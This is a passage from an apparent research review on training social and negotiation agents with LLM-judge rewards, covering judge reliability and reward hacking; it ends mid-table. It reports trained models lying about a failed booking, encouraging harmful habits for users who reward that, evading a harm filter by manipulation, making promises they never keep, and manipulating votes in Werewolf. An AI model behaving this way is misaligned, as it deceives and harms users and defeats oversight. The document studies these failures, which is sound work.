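In the rerun, simulation without Shapley values scored 6.89, and Shapley values without simulation scored 6.96. The second variant is puzzling as described, because it assigns every group the full conversation's final score. Taken literally, that would make every Shapley value zero.

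The most direct evidence on credit assignment comes from five expert annotators, who compared the scores that the SAVOIR and SOTOPIA-RL reward models gave to individual utterances. They judged SAVOIR's division of credit fairer in 67% of comparisons and SOTOPIA-RL's fairer in 16%.

### Learning from live conversations

SOTOPIA-RL and SAVOIR label finished conversations and then train the policy on single replies. *One Model, All Roles* introduces OMAR, which trains on whole conversations as they happen. One model plays every participant, using prompts that describe their roles. At each turn it writes a message for each participant, and all the messages are added to the shared history at the same time. Each participant receives a single reward at the end of the conversation.

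GRPO doesn't suit this arrangement because it compares independent attempts at the same task, and people in one conversation influence each other. OMAR instead uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older algorithm that trains an additional network, the value network, to predict the final reward from the conversation so far. A turn's advantage measures how much better the conversation went than the value network predicted, and training makes turns with a positive advantage more likely.

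The calculation starts with the change in the prediction at each turn:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

V(sₜ) is the prediction before turn t, and rₜ is the reward at that turn, which is zero until the last one. The discount γ makes distant rewards count for slightly less. The advantage adds the later changes to the current one, with shrinking weights:

Aₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The setting λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much weight the sum gives to later changes in the prediction. Suppose the network predicts 5, 7 and 6 before the seller's three turns, the final reward is 8, and there is no discount. The changes are +2, −1 and +2, so the predicted reward fell after the second turn. With λ at 0, these changes are the advantages, and training discourages the second turn. With λ at 1, each advantage is the final reward minus the prediction, which gives +3, +1 and +2. The second turn now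 gets credit because the final reward was higher than the prediction before it. A lower λ makes the advantages depend more on the value network's predictions, which are unreliable early in training, and less on the outcome, which also reflects everything else that happened.

A conversation also contains thousands of tokens, the word fragments that a language model writes one at a time. Passing one final reward back through all of them gives very noisy estimates. OMAR first treats each turn as a single step and calculates its advantage. It then uses that advantage as the reward at the end of the turn and calculates an advantage for each token in the turn.

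OMAR's policy and SOTOPIA-RL's policy each had 100 conversations with the untrained model on SOTOPIA. OMAR's policy did better on the rewarded dimensions, and its lead was larger on qualities not named in the reward, such as seeking compromise. The test setup favours OMAR, because GPT-5 was the judge and had also supplied OMAR's training rewards, whereas SOTOPIA-RL had trained on GPT-4o's labels.

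In one example of the skills the model learned, a player who wants fried chicken tonight promises a trip to a salad bar tomorrow. The promise helps win agreement, and the player never has to keep it because the episode ends before tomorrow.

The team also trained a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, on Werewolf, a party game in which a few players are secretly werewolves and the group votes after each round to eliminate someone. The werewolves know each other and win if they equal or outnumber the villagers. Players on the winning side got a reward of 1 and the losers got 0, with a 25% reduction for players eliminated early. Training raised the werewolves' win rate from about 55% to 72%.

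Werewolves who survived to the end hid their identity in 59% of interactions, against 35% for those voted out. They also manipulated votes more often (43% against 26%). Villagers who survived were better at recognising deception (51% against 34%). These figures compare survivors with eliminated players, so they link the behaviours to success but don't show how much training increased them.

Rewarding only the result could also give a poor turn a high advantage because its episode ended well, as in the example with λ at 1. Werewolf makes this worse because one team always wins, however badly everyone plays. The small models often repeated the game's instructions, mixed languages or copied other players, and a lucky win rewarded these mistakes.

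The team used three remedies. First, they ran supervised training on good examples, including games played by human experts. Second, during reinforcement learning, GPT-5 checked whether each utterance was natural, showed some reasoning, followed the format and avoided the common kinds of degenerate text. An utterance that failed got a turn-level reward of zero, whatever the final result. Third, they stopped training when many turns failed the check or when the policy's choices kept becoming more random. Training easily collapsed without these measures, so even a game with a clear winner needed a judge to inspect the turns.

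### Scoring every turn against a rubric

*SocialRL* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also trains on whole conversations with PPO, but gives a reward at every turn. A judge scores each message on six dimensions: progress toward the goal, suitability of the tactic, tact toward the other person, consistency with the character, coherence with the conversation, and general quality.

For each dimension, the judge writes two to four pass-or-fail criteria that fit the current situation, and the score is the fraction of these that the message passes. The same model writes and applies the criteria in a single step, with the message already in its input, so it could write criteria that suit the message.

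The judge also weights each dimension according to the stage of the conversation. Coherence and rapport count most early on, and progress toward the goal counts more in the middle. At the end, the weights balance closing the matter with keeping the relationship intact. The weights add up to 1, and none can exceed 0.5. The reward for each turn is the weighted score multiplied by 0.3, and the final turn also earns the full score for the outcome.

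The researchers tested versions of the method on 259 held-out scenarios from SOTOPIA-π, a collection of synthetic social tasks. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B and the partner was GPT-5.5. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored the turns in training, and DeepSeek-v4-flash judged the results. The relationship measure runs from −1 to 1 and shows how much the partner's opinion of the agent changed.

| Version | Goals achieved | Relationship change |
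|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.5% | 0.458 |
| Outcome reward only | 53.2% | 0.460 |
| Full reward, GRPO instead of PPO | 53.4% | 0.436 |
| No reward for advancing the goal | 55.3% | 0.486 |
| Equal weights throughout | 58.7% | 0.472 |
| Weights for each stage set by hand | 60.4% | 0.487 |
| No reward for tact | 61.8% | 0.401 |
| Full method | 63.3% | 0.516 |

Almost all of the improvement in reaching goals disappears without the turn rewards. By contrast, OMAR learned from a reward at the end, perhaps because its reward on SOTOPIA combined seven graded scores, while the main outcome measure here is a strict yes or no. Changing the weights by stage adds a few points, and removing the reward for tact mostly harms the relationship.

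Wang and colleagues attribute GRPO's weak result to the average it uses for comparison. At the fifth turn, one conversation may be close to a deal and another close to collapse, yet GRPO compares both with the same group average. PPO's value network makes a separate prediction for each conversation. SOTOPIA-RL avoids most of this problem because it compares several replies to the same conversation history.

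One example shows how much the score depends on whom the judge credits with the solution. Ethan has to get Benjamin to play a board game faster without offending him. With the untrained model playing Ethan, Benjamin suggests a one-minute limit and Ethan politely agrees. The judge scored this 0 because the solution wasn't Ethan's. With the trained model, Benjamin mentions a timer first, Ethan proposes using it on the next turn, and they settle on ninety seconds. The judge scored this 1. In both conversations, the game speeds up and Benjamin's opinion of Ethan improves by the same amount.

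### Measuring the change after each reply

*Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding*, from August 2026, divides the agent's work into two steps. The policy first reasons about the situation and writes a short strategy with an objective for the next message. It then writes the message with the strategy, but not the reasoning, in its context.

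A judge scores progress toward the goal from 0 to 10 before and after each message. The method divides a gain by the largest gain still possible and a loss by the largest possible loss, then maps the result onto a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means no change. A message that raises the score from 4 to 7 and one that raises it from 8 to 9 both achieve half of the possible gain, so both earn 0.75. A small concession near the goal can therefore earn as much as a much larger advance midway.

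This approach needs a judge that can detect small changes. To test this, the team made eight nearly identical versions of the context in each of 50 dialogues by adding a space, changing the punctuation or swapping a single word. The scores for the eight versions still had variances of up to 0.6. If the replies in a GRPO group are about equally good, noise like this determines which replies training favours.

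The method therefore checks the variance of the goal scores across a group of eight replies. If the variance is above 0.3, the replies earn the goal reward. Otherwise they earn a score for how well they follow the strategy. In both cases, the reward shrinks if a reply repeats pairs of words from the agent's previous message. The strategy earns separate rewards for its predicted effect, for including both guidance and an objective, and for the progress made by a message based on it.

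The team also tried having the policy label each turn as goal-oriented or social, which determined the reward that applied. After about 50 training steps, the policy chose the social label every time. The researchers suspect a mismatch in scale, since the strategy score went up to 5 and the goal reward only to 1. The resulting agent scored 7.05 on SOTOPIA-hard, slightly below the 7.11 it had reached from imitation alone.

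The agent reached 7.65 with the variance check and 7.23 when both steps used only the goal reward. Claude 3.5 Sonnet supplied the training rewards and GPT-4o judged the test, so the agent couldn't have gained simply by learning GPT-4o's particular preferences from the rewards. Unlike SOTOPIA-RL's agent, which scored 7.17, this agent writes out its thinking and a strategy before every message, so part of its lead may come from the extra computation.

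### Comparing the scores

All of the results below are for agents built on Qwen2.5-7B.

| Method | Partner in the test | Judge in the test | Goal score on SOTOPIA-hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOTOPIA-RL | Behaviour-cloned model | GPT-4o | 7.81 |
| SOTOPIA-RL | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 7.17 |
| SAVOIR | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 7.18 |
| Strategy and variance check | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 7.65 |
| SocialRL | Average over four models | DeepSeek-v4-flash | 5.99 |
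| OMAR | Untrained Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5 | Not tested on this set |

Some judge models give higher scores than others, so SocialRL's 5.99 doesn't mean that it is the weakest method. To check for reward hacking, Yu and colleagues had several models judge the same SOTOPIA-RL agent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave it 7.35 and GPT-4 gave it 8.25, a gap larger than most of the improvements these papers report. The partner also affects the score. SOTOPIA-RL's drops from 7.81 to 7.17 when GPT-4o plays the other side.

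Wang and colleagues made a fairer comparison by retraining SOTOPIA-RL on their own data and testing it alongside SocialRL with the same judge and partners. On SOTOPIA-hard, SOTOPIA-RL averaged 5.09 and SocialRL averaged 5.99. SocialRL scored higher with the three newer partner models but lower with Qwen2.5-7B, where it scored 6.34 to SOTOPIA-RL's 6.92.

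## How closely do the model's scores match people's, before and after training?

A language model gave every score in the comparison of SOTOPIA agents. To check whether such scores are meaningful, researchers have people score the same transcripts and calculate the correlation between the two sets of scores. The correlation is 1 when the two sets rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated.

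A correlation doesn't measure the level of the scores. If people give three conversations 4, 5 and 6, and the judge gives them 6, 7 and 8, the correlation is 1 although each of the judge's scores is two points too high. A judge's scores can therefore correlate well with people's and still overstate how much an agent has improved.

### GPT-4 as a judge in 2023

Zhou and colleagues asked screened online workers to rate both characters in 200 SOTOPIA episodes. They averaged the workers' ratings and compared them with ratings from GPT-4, which received the same instructions. The table shows the correlations separately for characters played by language models and by people.

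| Dimension | Played by models | Played by people |
|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Financial and material benefits | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Relationship | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Believability | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Social rules | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Knowledge | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Secret | 0.22 | Not reported |

When GPT-4 disagreed with people, its score was more often too high than too low, especially on secrets and social rules. On those two dimensions, scoring too high means overlooking leaks and bad conduct. The low correlation for secrets may also be partly statistical. GPT-4 gave models an average secrets score of about −0.1 on a scale that goes down to −10, so leaks were evidently rare, and misjudging a handful of them could largely determine the correlation.

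On most dimensions, GPT-4's scores were further from the human ratings when people played the characters. This is a drawback for training, because a policy that learns to talk more like a person produces conversations more like the ones GPT-4 scored less accurately. *LIFELONG SOTOPIA* (2025) also found that when agents went through a chain of episodes, GPT-4 began to overrate believability later in the chain, when it had much more text to read.

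### Newer judges

The most relevant recent test is in *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a set of negotiations adapted from business-school courses. The deal shows how much money each side won, but the researchers also wanted to know how often negotiators lied and what reputation they would leave behind.

To count lies, a judge reads the transcript alongside both sides' private instructions. It lists factual claims that contradict the instructions, as well as any people, approvals or rules that a negotiator invented for leverage. Vague statements such as "budget is tight" don't count. To rate reputation, a judge scores each side from 0 to 100 on integrity, reliability, reciprocity, collaboration and conduct, then averages the five scores. Two people and eight models scored the same 96 transcripts. The table shows how each model's scores correlated with the average of the two people's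 scores.

| Judge | Lies | Reputation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.21 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.21 | 0.61 |

The two people's scores correlated with each other at 0.64 for lies and 0.76 for reputation, so the best models agreed with people about as well as the people agreed with each other. This comparison slightly favors the models, because they were compared with the average of two people's scores, which is less noisy than one person's, and because Zhu and colleagues picked the best of eight judges using the same transcripts they used to measure its accuracy.

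Claude Opus 4.5 was the second-best judge of reputation but one of the worst at counting lies, so a designer who checked it only on reputation would miss the weakness. This would matter in training because models that lied more than their opponents tended to get better deals. An increase of one standard deviation in the difference between a model's lies per message and its opponent's was associated with a share of the gains about 1.9 percentage points larger.

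Yu and colleagues tested GPT-4o on a finer task, scoring how much each utterance contributed to the result. Four people labelled the utterances in 20 conversations. Their labels correlated with one another at 0.72 to 0.93, and GPT-4o's correlated with theirs at 0.64 to 0.77. These results are for a prompt that the team had already refined using earlier human annotations.

In other kinds of dialogue, judges tend to match people better on concrete questions than on the quality of a whole conversation. *ToolTurns* (2026) tested assistants that use software tools over several turns. The judge's agreement with people, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.68 on whether the assistant had completed the task and 0.53 on the quality of the dialogue. The assistants ranked quite differently on the two kinds of score, with a correlation of 0.23, so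 a pleasant, coherent conversation was a poor sign that the assistant had completed the task.

*Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026) found a similar pattern for programming assistants, with a kappa of 0.70 on naturalness and 0.51 on coherence. But when people clearly rated one assistant as more coherent than another, the judge ranked them the same way 84% of the time. Ranking finished systems is easier because errors on single conversations average out. GRPO depends on distinguishing between a few responses to the same prompt, which is harder.

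*SocialGym* (2026) reports a much higher figure. It applied SOTOPIA's seven dimensions to competitive games with known results, and the player who did better in the game also had the higher judge score in 92.5% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. But the transcripts given to the judge included the results. Without the goal score, the figure fell to 81.0%, and even that may be inflated if including the result raises the winner's scores on the other dimensions.

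At the other extreme, *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) compared a judge's scores for outreach messages with those of three volunteers and found a correlation of only 0.17. These were single messages rather than conversations, but they resemble the opening of a sales negotiation because both try to win someone's interest. The same study found a correlation of 0.58 for image generation, so a judge's agreement with people on one task is little guide to its agreement on another.

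*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) reviews earlier work and concludes that well-prompted judges agree with people at least as well as people agree with each other. The best judges of negotiation fit that conclusion. Human-level agreement is a reasonable standard for a judge that only measures agents, but a weak one for a judge that trains them, because a policy can learn to exploit one judge's consistent mistakes. Repeatable scores aren't necessarily accurate, either. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) describes a study in which two small judges gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with human ratings.

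### Biases that a negotiator could learn to serve

When a language model judges two texts, its choice can depend on which one comes first, because it reads the prompt as a single sequence and swapping the texts changes that sequence. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends running each comparison in both orders and, if the verdict changes, declaring a tie or asking a person. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* randomised the order when a judge compared pairs of bargaining dialogues. Randomising stops the order bias from favouring one method overall, but the bias can still decide individual comparisons.

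In training, order bias mostly adds noise, because the policy doesn't control where its conversation appears. It becomes harmful if the software always puts the policy's conversation in the favoured position, since a conversation with a bad concession could then win the comparison. SOTOPIA's judges avoid the problem by giving scores instead of choosing between two conversations.

A policy can control the length of its messages. A longer message gives the judge more places to find what the rubric rewards, so a negotiator trained on this reward would surround each offer with explanations and reassurance. It might also keep talking after the deal. *SOTOPIA-Ω* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) notes that a dialogue can score high on SOTOPIA's scale when the agent achieves its goal in the first turn and then wanders off topic. One remedy in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* is to cap each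 text at 120% of the shorter one's length. This is risky in a negotiation because it could cut the last sentence, which may contain the price.

Evidence for order and length bias usually comes from single answers, so it is much less certain how strongly either bias affects the score of a twenty-turn negotiation.

Judges also tend to favour text like their own. Researchers first described this as a preference for a model's own writing, but *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* reports that later work linked it to how familiar the text is to the judge, whichever model wrote it. A negotiator could therefore gain points by adopting the judge's phrasing without making better offers. This matters for SOTOPIA agents because many begin by imitating GPT-4 or GPT-4o, and the same model then scores them.

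Zhu and colleagues measured this bias in negotiations by comparing each judge's scores for models from its own company with the other judges' scores for the same side of the same transcript. On reputation, GPT and Gemini judges gave their own families about one extra point out of 100, while Claude judges took about one point away. On lies, Grok judges counted 0.08 fewer per message for Grok models, while GPT judges counted 0.06 more for GPT models. Removing all same-family scores moved no model more than two places in a ranking of 13. Zhu and colleagues call the effects small, which is fair for the ranking. But Grok 4 told only about 0.11 lies per message by the main judge's count, so an error of 0.08 would matter if the count were used as a reward.

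Two studies of sensitive conversations also found no simple favouritism. In *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026), GPT-4o's scores for its own dialogues were no more inflated than its scores for other models' dialogues. *PsychAgent* (2026) compared Gemini 3's scores for counselling sessions with those of human raters. Gemini 3's average error against one rater was almost zero, but it was slightly generous to the team's own agent and clearly harsh on a weaker one. Errors that favour one style of counselling over another can cancel out in an average. All of these tests compared models from different companies, and none measured what happens when a policy trains toward the judge's style.

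The bias most specific to negotiation is a preference for agreeable language. A judge model whose training favoured accommodating answers may score a friendly compromise as a success even when the agent gave up what it wanted. Zhou and colleagues saw this tendency in GPT-4 when it was playing a character. When two characters disagreed about what music to play, GPT-4 suggested that each choose a few songs, while people insisted on their own choice.

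In *PieArena*, when a model's lead in reputation was one standard deviation higher, its share of the gains was about 1.8 percentage points smaller. Rewarding reputation would therefore push a policy toward taking a smaller share if nothing else in the reward protected the policy's own interests. The result doesn't prove that the judge is biased, because the rubric deliberately rewards openness and joint problem-solving, and people's ratings followed the judge's fairly closely.

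Judgments of tact also depend on language and culture. In *EmplifAI* (2026), a study of Japanese conversations with medical patients, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a GPT model close to 5 out of 5 on all seven measures, but human raters did not give that model's Japanese dialogues perfect scores. For most of the other models, Gemini's scores correlated moderately or strongly with the human raters' scores. A judge that gives nearly every reply full marks can't reward one reply over another. The study also didn't cover negotiation, where people in different countries may disagree about how direct a refusal should be.

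### SOTOPIA-π: training on conversations the judge liked

The first warning about training came from *SOTOPIA-π* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024). The team used GPT-4 to generate 100 new social tasks for each round of training, collected ten conversations per task, and had GPT-4 rate how well each character achieved its goal. They then fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a small open model, to produce the messages in the highest-rated conversations. This is a mild way of training on a judge's scores, because the scores are used only to select examples, with no trial and error to find higher-scoring messages.

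In behaviour cloning, Mistral learned to imitate conversations in which GPT-4 played both characters. In self-reinforcement, Mistral played both characters itself and learned from the top fifth of those conversations. The best agent went through behaviour cloning and then self-reinforcement.

To test the agents, the team had each one talk with GPT-3.5 in the 14 hard scenarios. GPT-4 and human raters scored the same 28 conversations for each agent. The last column shows the correlation between their scores for each agent.

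| Agent | Goal score, GPT-4 | Goal score, people | Difference | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B before training | 3.25 | 2.89 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| Self-reinforcement only | 3.96 | 3.32 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Behaviour cloning only | 4.82 | 3.55 | 1.27 | 0.73 |
| Behaviour cloning, then self-reinforcement | 5.71 | 4.29 | 1.42 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4 | 5.89 | 5.25 | 0.64 | 0.86 |

Training raised Mistral's score by 2.46 points when GPT-4 did the scoring and by 1.40 points when people did. That closed 93% of the initial gap between Mistral and GPT-4 by GPT-4's scores, but 59% by people's. The improvement was probably real, but GPT-4's scores overstated it.

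Most of the exaggeration appeared with behaviour cloning, which widened the gap between GPT-4's scores and people's by 0.91 points. Self-reinforcement widened it by 0.28 points on its own and by 0.15 after behaviour cloning. A preference for familiar text may explain part of this, since behaviour cloning taught Mistral to write like GPT-4. It can't explain all of it, because GPT-4 overrated its own agent by only 0.64 points. Perhaps the small model learned GPT-4's style more easily than its skill.

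Averaged over all seven dimensions, GPT-4 scored the agent 0.84 points higher than people did before training and 0.85 points higher after. The gap widened mainly on knowledge and on the goal score, which the team had used to select the training data. On believability, people's ratings rose by 2.05 points after the full training, while GPT-4's rose by less than half as much because it had already scored the untrained model far too high. On relationships, people rated the trained agent slightly higher than GPT-4 did.

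Training helped the agent's partner, GPT-3.5, more than the agent itself. Human raters' goal scores rose from 2.89 to 4.29 for the agent and from 2.98 to 5.55 for GPT-3.5. By contrast, GPT-4 scored 5.25 in the agent's role, and its partner scored 3.64. SOTOPIA-π suggests that its agents became better at reaching agreements that satisfy both sides. The scores also fit an agent that had learned to give way politely, which GPT-4 may have wrongly scored as success.

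Training did little obvious harm elsewhere. Mistral's score on a broad test of knowledge fell from 49.2% to 48.6%. In one scenario, the model played a character who wanted to injure someone. The character expressed an intention to go ahead in all nine trials with the untrained model, and in 44% of trials with the trained agent.

The human results are imprecise because there were so few conversations. The trained agent's score of 4.29 is not significantly different from GPT-4's 5.25 (p = 0.21), and its gain over the untrained model falls just short of significance (p = 0.06). The team also replaced about 20% of the human annotations because two raters disagreed strongly, which makes the raters look more consistent than they were. All of the raters lived in the United States or the United Kingdom.

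### SOTOPIA-RL: a large gain for the judge and a small one for people

A year later, Yu and colleagues repeated the comparison with reinforcement learning. They tested three agents built on Qwen2.5-7B. One was trained with the SOTOPIA-π recipe, one with a reward for the goal alone, and one with the full SOTOPIA-RL reward for goal, relationship and knowledge.

| Training method | Goal score, GPT-4o | Gain | Goal score, people | Gain | Correlation |
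|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOTOPIA-π recipe | 6.84 | | 5.41 | | 0.674 |
| Goal reward only | 7.21 | +0.37 | 5.80 | +0.39 | 0.754 |
| Full SOTOPIA-RL reward | 7.81 | +0.60 | 5.89 | +0.09 | 0.866 |

Moving from the SOTOPIA-π recipe to the goal reward raised GPT-4o's scores and the human raters' scores by about the same amount. Moving to the full reward then added 0.60 points to GPT-4o's scores but only 0.09 to the human scores. Over both changes, GPT-4o's scores rose by 0.97 and the human scores by 0.48. GPT-4o scored the first two agents about 1.4 points higher than people did, and the third 1.92 points higher.

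Yu and colleagues conclude that their agent isn't reward hacking. They argue that an agent that had only learned the quirks of one judge or one partner would lose its advantage when either changed, so they tested theirs with five of each. The agent trained on the full reward beat both the one trained on the goal reward and the behaviour-cloned starting point in every case. They also point to the human scores, which rose with each method, and to the rising correlation.

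Testing the agent with different partners is useful, but the results vary more than the conclusion suggests. With GPT-4o as the partner, the SOTOPIA-RL agent scored 1.48 points higher than the behaviour-cloned model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it scored only 0.17 points higher, and its average over all seven dimensions was lower. The agent trained on the goal reward alone scored lower than the behaviour-cloned model with two of the five partners. GPT-4o was the judge throughout, so these results can't be used to check its judgment for errors.

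The test with different judges addresses that problem more directly. The table shows how each judge's scores changed from the goal reward to the full reward, alongside the human scores.

| Judge | Goal reward only | Full reward | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.21 | 7.81 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4 | 7.35 | 8.25 | 0.90 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.49 | 7.35 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7.05 | 7.75 | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.49 | 8.05 | 0.56 |
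| People | 5.80 | 5.89 | 0.09 |

All five models saw a substantial gain that people barely noticed. Their agreement makes it unlikely that the agent had found a weakness peculiar to GPT-4o. It can't rule out a weakness that they all have. Suppose that judge j's score for a conversation has three parts:

Sⱼ = Q + B + Eⱼ

Q is the quality that people would see, B is an error all the judges share, and Eⱼ is an error specific to judge j. Averaging over more judges reduces the contribution of Eⱼ but does not change B. The average gain over the five judges is 0.72 points. If the human scores were exact, 0.09 of this would be a gain in Q and the remaining 0.63 would come mostly from B.

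Judge models plausibly share errors, because companies train them on similar text and with similar kinds of human feedback. These errors can be hard to see before a policy is trained on the judges' scores. If two judges shared large errors, their scores should agree with each other more than with people's. *MultiTalk* (2026) tested two judges on conversations with several speakers, and their scores correlated with each other at 0.72 to 0.84 and with people's at 0.73 to 0.89, which gives no sign of a large shared error. But a policy trained on such scores can learn to produce the unusual conversations that all the judges overrate.

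Length may explain some of the gap between the model's scores and people's. The agent trained with the SOTOPIA-π recipe averaged 36 words per message, the one with the goal reward 52, and the one with the full reward 77. People playing SOTOPIA's hardest scenarios averaged 17. Conversations with the full-reward agent averaged 19.6 turns, almost the limit of 20. Yu and colleagues present the longer messages and conversations as evidence that the agent stays engaged and avoids curt, formulaic replies. Some of the extra length may well have been useful, since the goal-reward agent also wrote much longer messages than the SOTOPIA-π agent and people rated it higher. To separate length from quality, someone would have to compare human and model scores for conversations of similar length.

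The rising correlation shows that GPT-4o and people increasingly agreed about which of an agent's conversations were better, but not whether they agreed about how good the conversations were. The correlations are also imprecise. With 28 conversations per agent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.40 to 0.84 for the correlation of 0.674, and from about 0.73 to 0.94 for the correlation of 0.866. The fall from 0.76 to 0.58 in SOTOPIA-π is just as uncertain.

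The same caution applies to the case against SOTOPIA-RL. Yu and colleagues give no margin of error for the human scores, but the SOTOPIA-π study used the same number of conversations, and its published tests imply a standard error of roughly 0.7 points or more for the difference between two agents. If so, 28 conversations can't distinguish a true gain of 0.09 from one of 0.60. The GPT-4o averages are also those reported for the full test of 140 conversations, so the human and GPT-4o scores probably don't cover the same sample. In SOTOPIA-π, moving from 140 conversations to 28 changed GPT-4's average score for one agent by 0.59 points.

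The human scores therefore fail to confirm the improvement from the full reward, which is the paper's main contribution, but they don't prove that the agent exploited its judge. A few hundred more human ratings, including some for the behaviour-cloned starting point, would make the answer much clearer. The team describes collecting ratings for that model but leaves them out of its published comparison.

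The match between the model's scores and people's matters beyond one paper because other researchers build on the same scores. *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (2025) lists three earlier projects, including SOTOPIA-π, that tested their social agents only in SOTOPIA. If SOTOPIA's judges share an error, a series of methods can appear to improve by exploiting that error more effectively.

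### A case where people rejected the result

Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, found a much sharper disagreement between a judge and people. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to write the next message in everyday conversations about work, school and family. Another copy of Qwen2.5-3B acted as the judge, comparing each message with the one a person had written and giving up to 1 point for similar meaning and up to 1 for including the same information. They also tried to score intention and style, but dropped both because the judge's scores agreed poorly with people's.

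The reward rose steadily during training with GRPO, to about 1.4 out of 2, or about 1.8 when the model could write out its reasoning before replying. Two people then read 100 conversations and chose between the model's message and the real one, without knowing which was which. They preferred the untrained model's message 36.5% of the time, but never preferred one from either model trained on the judge's scores.

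Those models had become wordy and too accommodating, filling their replies with needless affirmations and side details. By contrast, a model trained only to imitate the real messages won 47% of comparisons, close to the 50% expected if people couldn't tell the difference. The data was therefore good enough to learn from, and the problem was the reward.

Gandhi and colleagues show that a judge's score can rise while people's opinion of the messages collapses. This is stronger evidence of reward hacking than anything in the SOTOPIA studies, but it comes from an easier case. Their 3-billion-parameter judge is far weaker than GPT-4o, the task was to write one message rather than to negotiate, and the raters preferred messages that sounded natural rather than ones that achieved a goal. The study doesn't show how much a stronger judge would slow reward hacking in a negotiation.

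None of these after-training tests had a person converse with the model. The raters in both SOTOPIA studies read transcripts of two models talking, unlike the ten users in the 2023 pilot, who at least judged a style they had chosen. Someone reading a transcript may admire a patient 77-word message that a buyer would find exhausting by the tenth turn. Yu and colleagues leave tests with human partners to future work.

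## What happens when the model being persuaded supplies the reward?

When a simulated customer or voter supplies the reward, training reinforces whatever wins the listener over, honest or not.

Suppose the seller of the antique chair falsely says that it dates from the 1820s, so the buyer model pays the full price. The reward correctly records that the buyer paid, so there is no scoring error to exploit, but training still makes the false claim more likely. A judge given the chair's age and a rubric that mentioned honesty could mark the claim down. The buyer can't, because its only information about the chair comes from the seller.

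A simulated buyer may also accept a pitch that a real one wouldn't. A more realistic buyer model would reduce that risk, but it might do nothing about the false date, since real buyers believe false claims too.

### Users who reward bad behaviour

In an early demonstration, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a user asks the model to book a trip, and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when they heard about the error, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users described a harmful habit and gave good ratings to replies that encouraged it. The model refused to encourage the habit before training,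 but learned to encourage it within a few rounds.

The team then changed the second setting so that most users rewarded good advice. Even when only 2% rewarded encouragement, the policy learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and encouraged them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed little change because they rarely contain the cues that trigger the behaviour.

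Williams and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the policy from lying about the booking. The policy instead learned to talk users out of the trip, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination, and the filter often missed this.

The researchers wrote the simulated users to reward harmful answers, and the conversations lasted only one or two turns. The experiments therefore show how a policy responds to such users, but not how common those users are.

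### Competing for an ordinary audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether harm also appears when nobody designs the audience to reward it. They gave two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, three writing tasks: a sales pitch for an electronics product on Amazon, a campaign statement for a real candidate, and a social media post about a news article. They prompted the models to write persuasively but stay true to the product description, biography or article.

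For each item, the model wrote two competing messages. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 listeners, each with a short biography, who wrote down their thoughts about both messages and chose one. The two sample biographies are of Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from the comedy *Galaxy Quest*, so the listeners were not a representative sample of shoppers. The sample prompts tell the listener to read the two messages but don't mention the original description, so the listener has no way to check a claim.

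El and Zou compared two ways of learning from these choices. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the message that most listeners preferred, along with the reasoning the model wrote before it. The losing message is discarded. Text feedback adds a second task, which is to predict what each listener thought. It minimises

L = −log π(winner | item) − Σᵢ log π(thoughtsᵢ | item, both messages)

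where π is the probability the model assigns to a text and the sum runs over the 20 listeners. The hope is that the thoughts show which parts of a pitch worked, whereas a bare choice rewards the whole pitch. Both methods are milder than GRPO, as SOTOPIA-π's was.

The trained models then competed against their untrained versions on 1,024 new items per task. GPT-4o checked every message for harmful content. In the table, the untrained model's win rate is 50% by definition, and the other figures are percentages of messages.

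| Measure | Qwen, untrained | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | Qwen, text feedback | Llama, untrained | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | Llama, text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: win rate | 50 | 50.08 | 50.52 | 50 | 56.26 | 55.93 |
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
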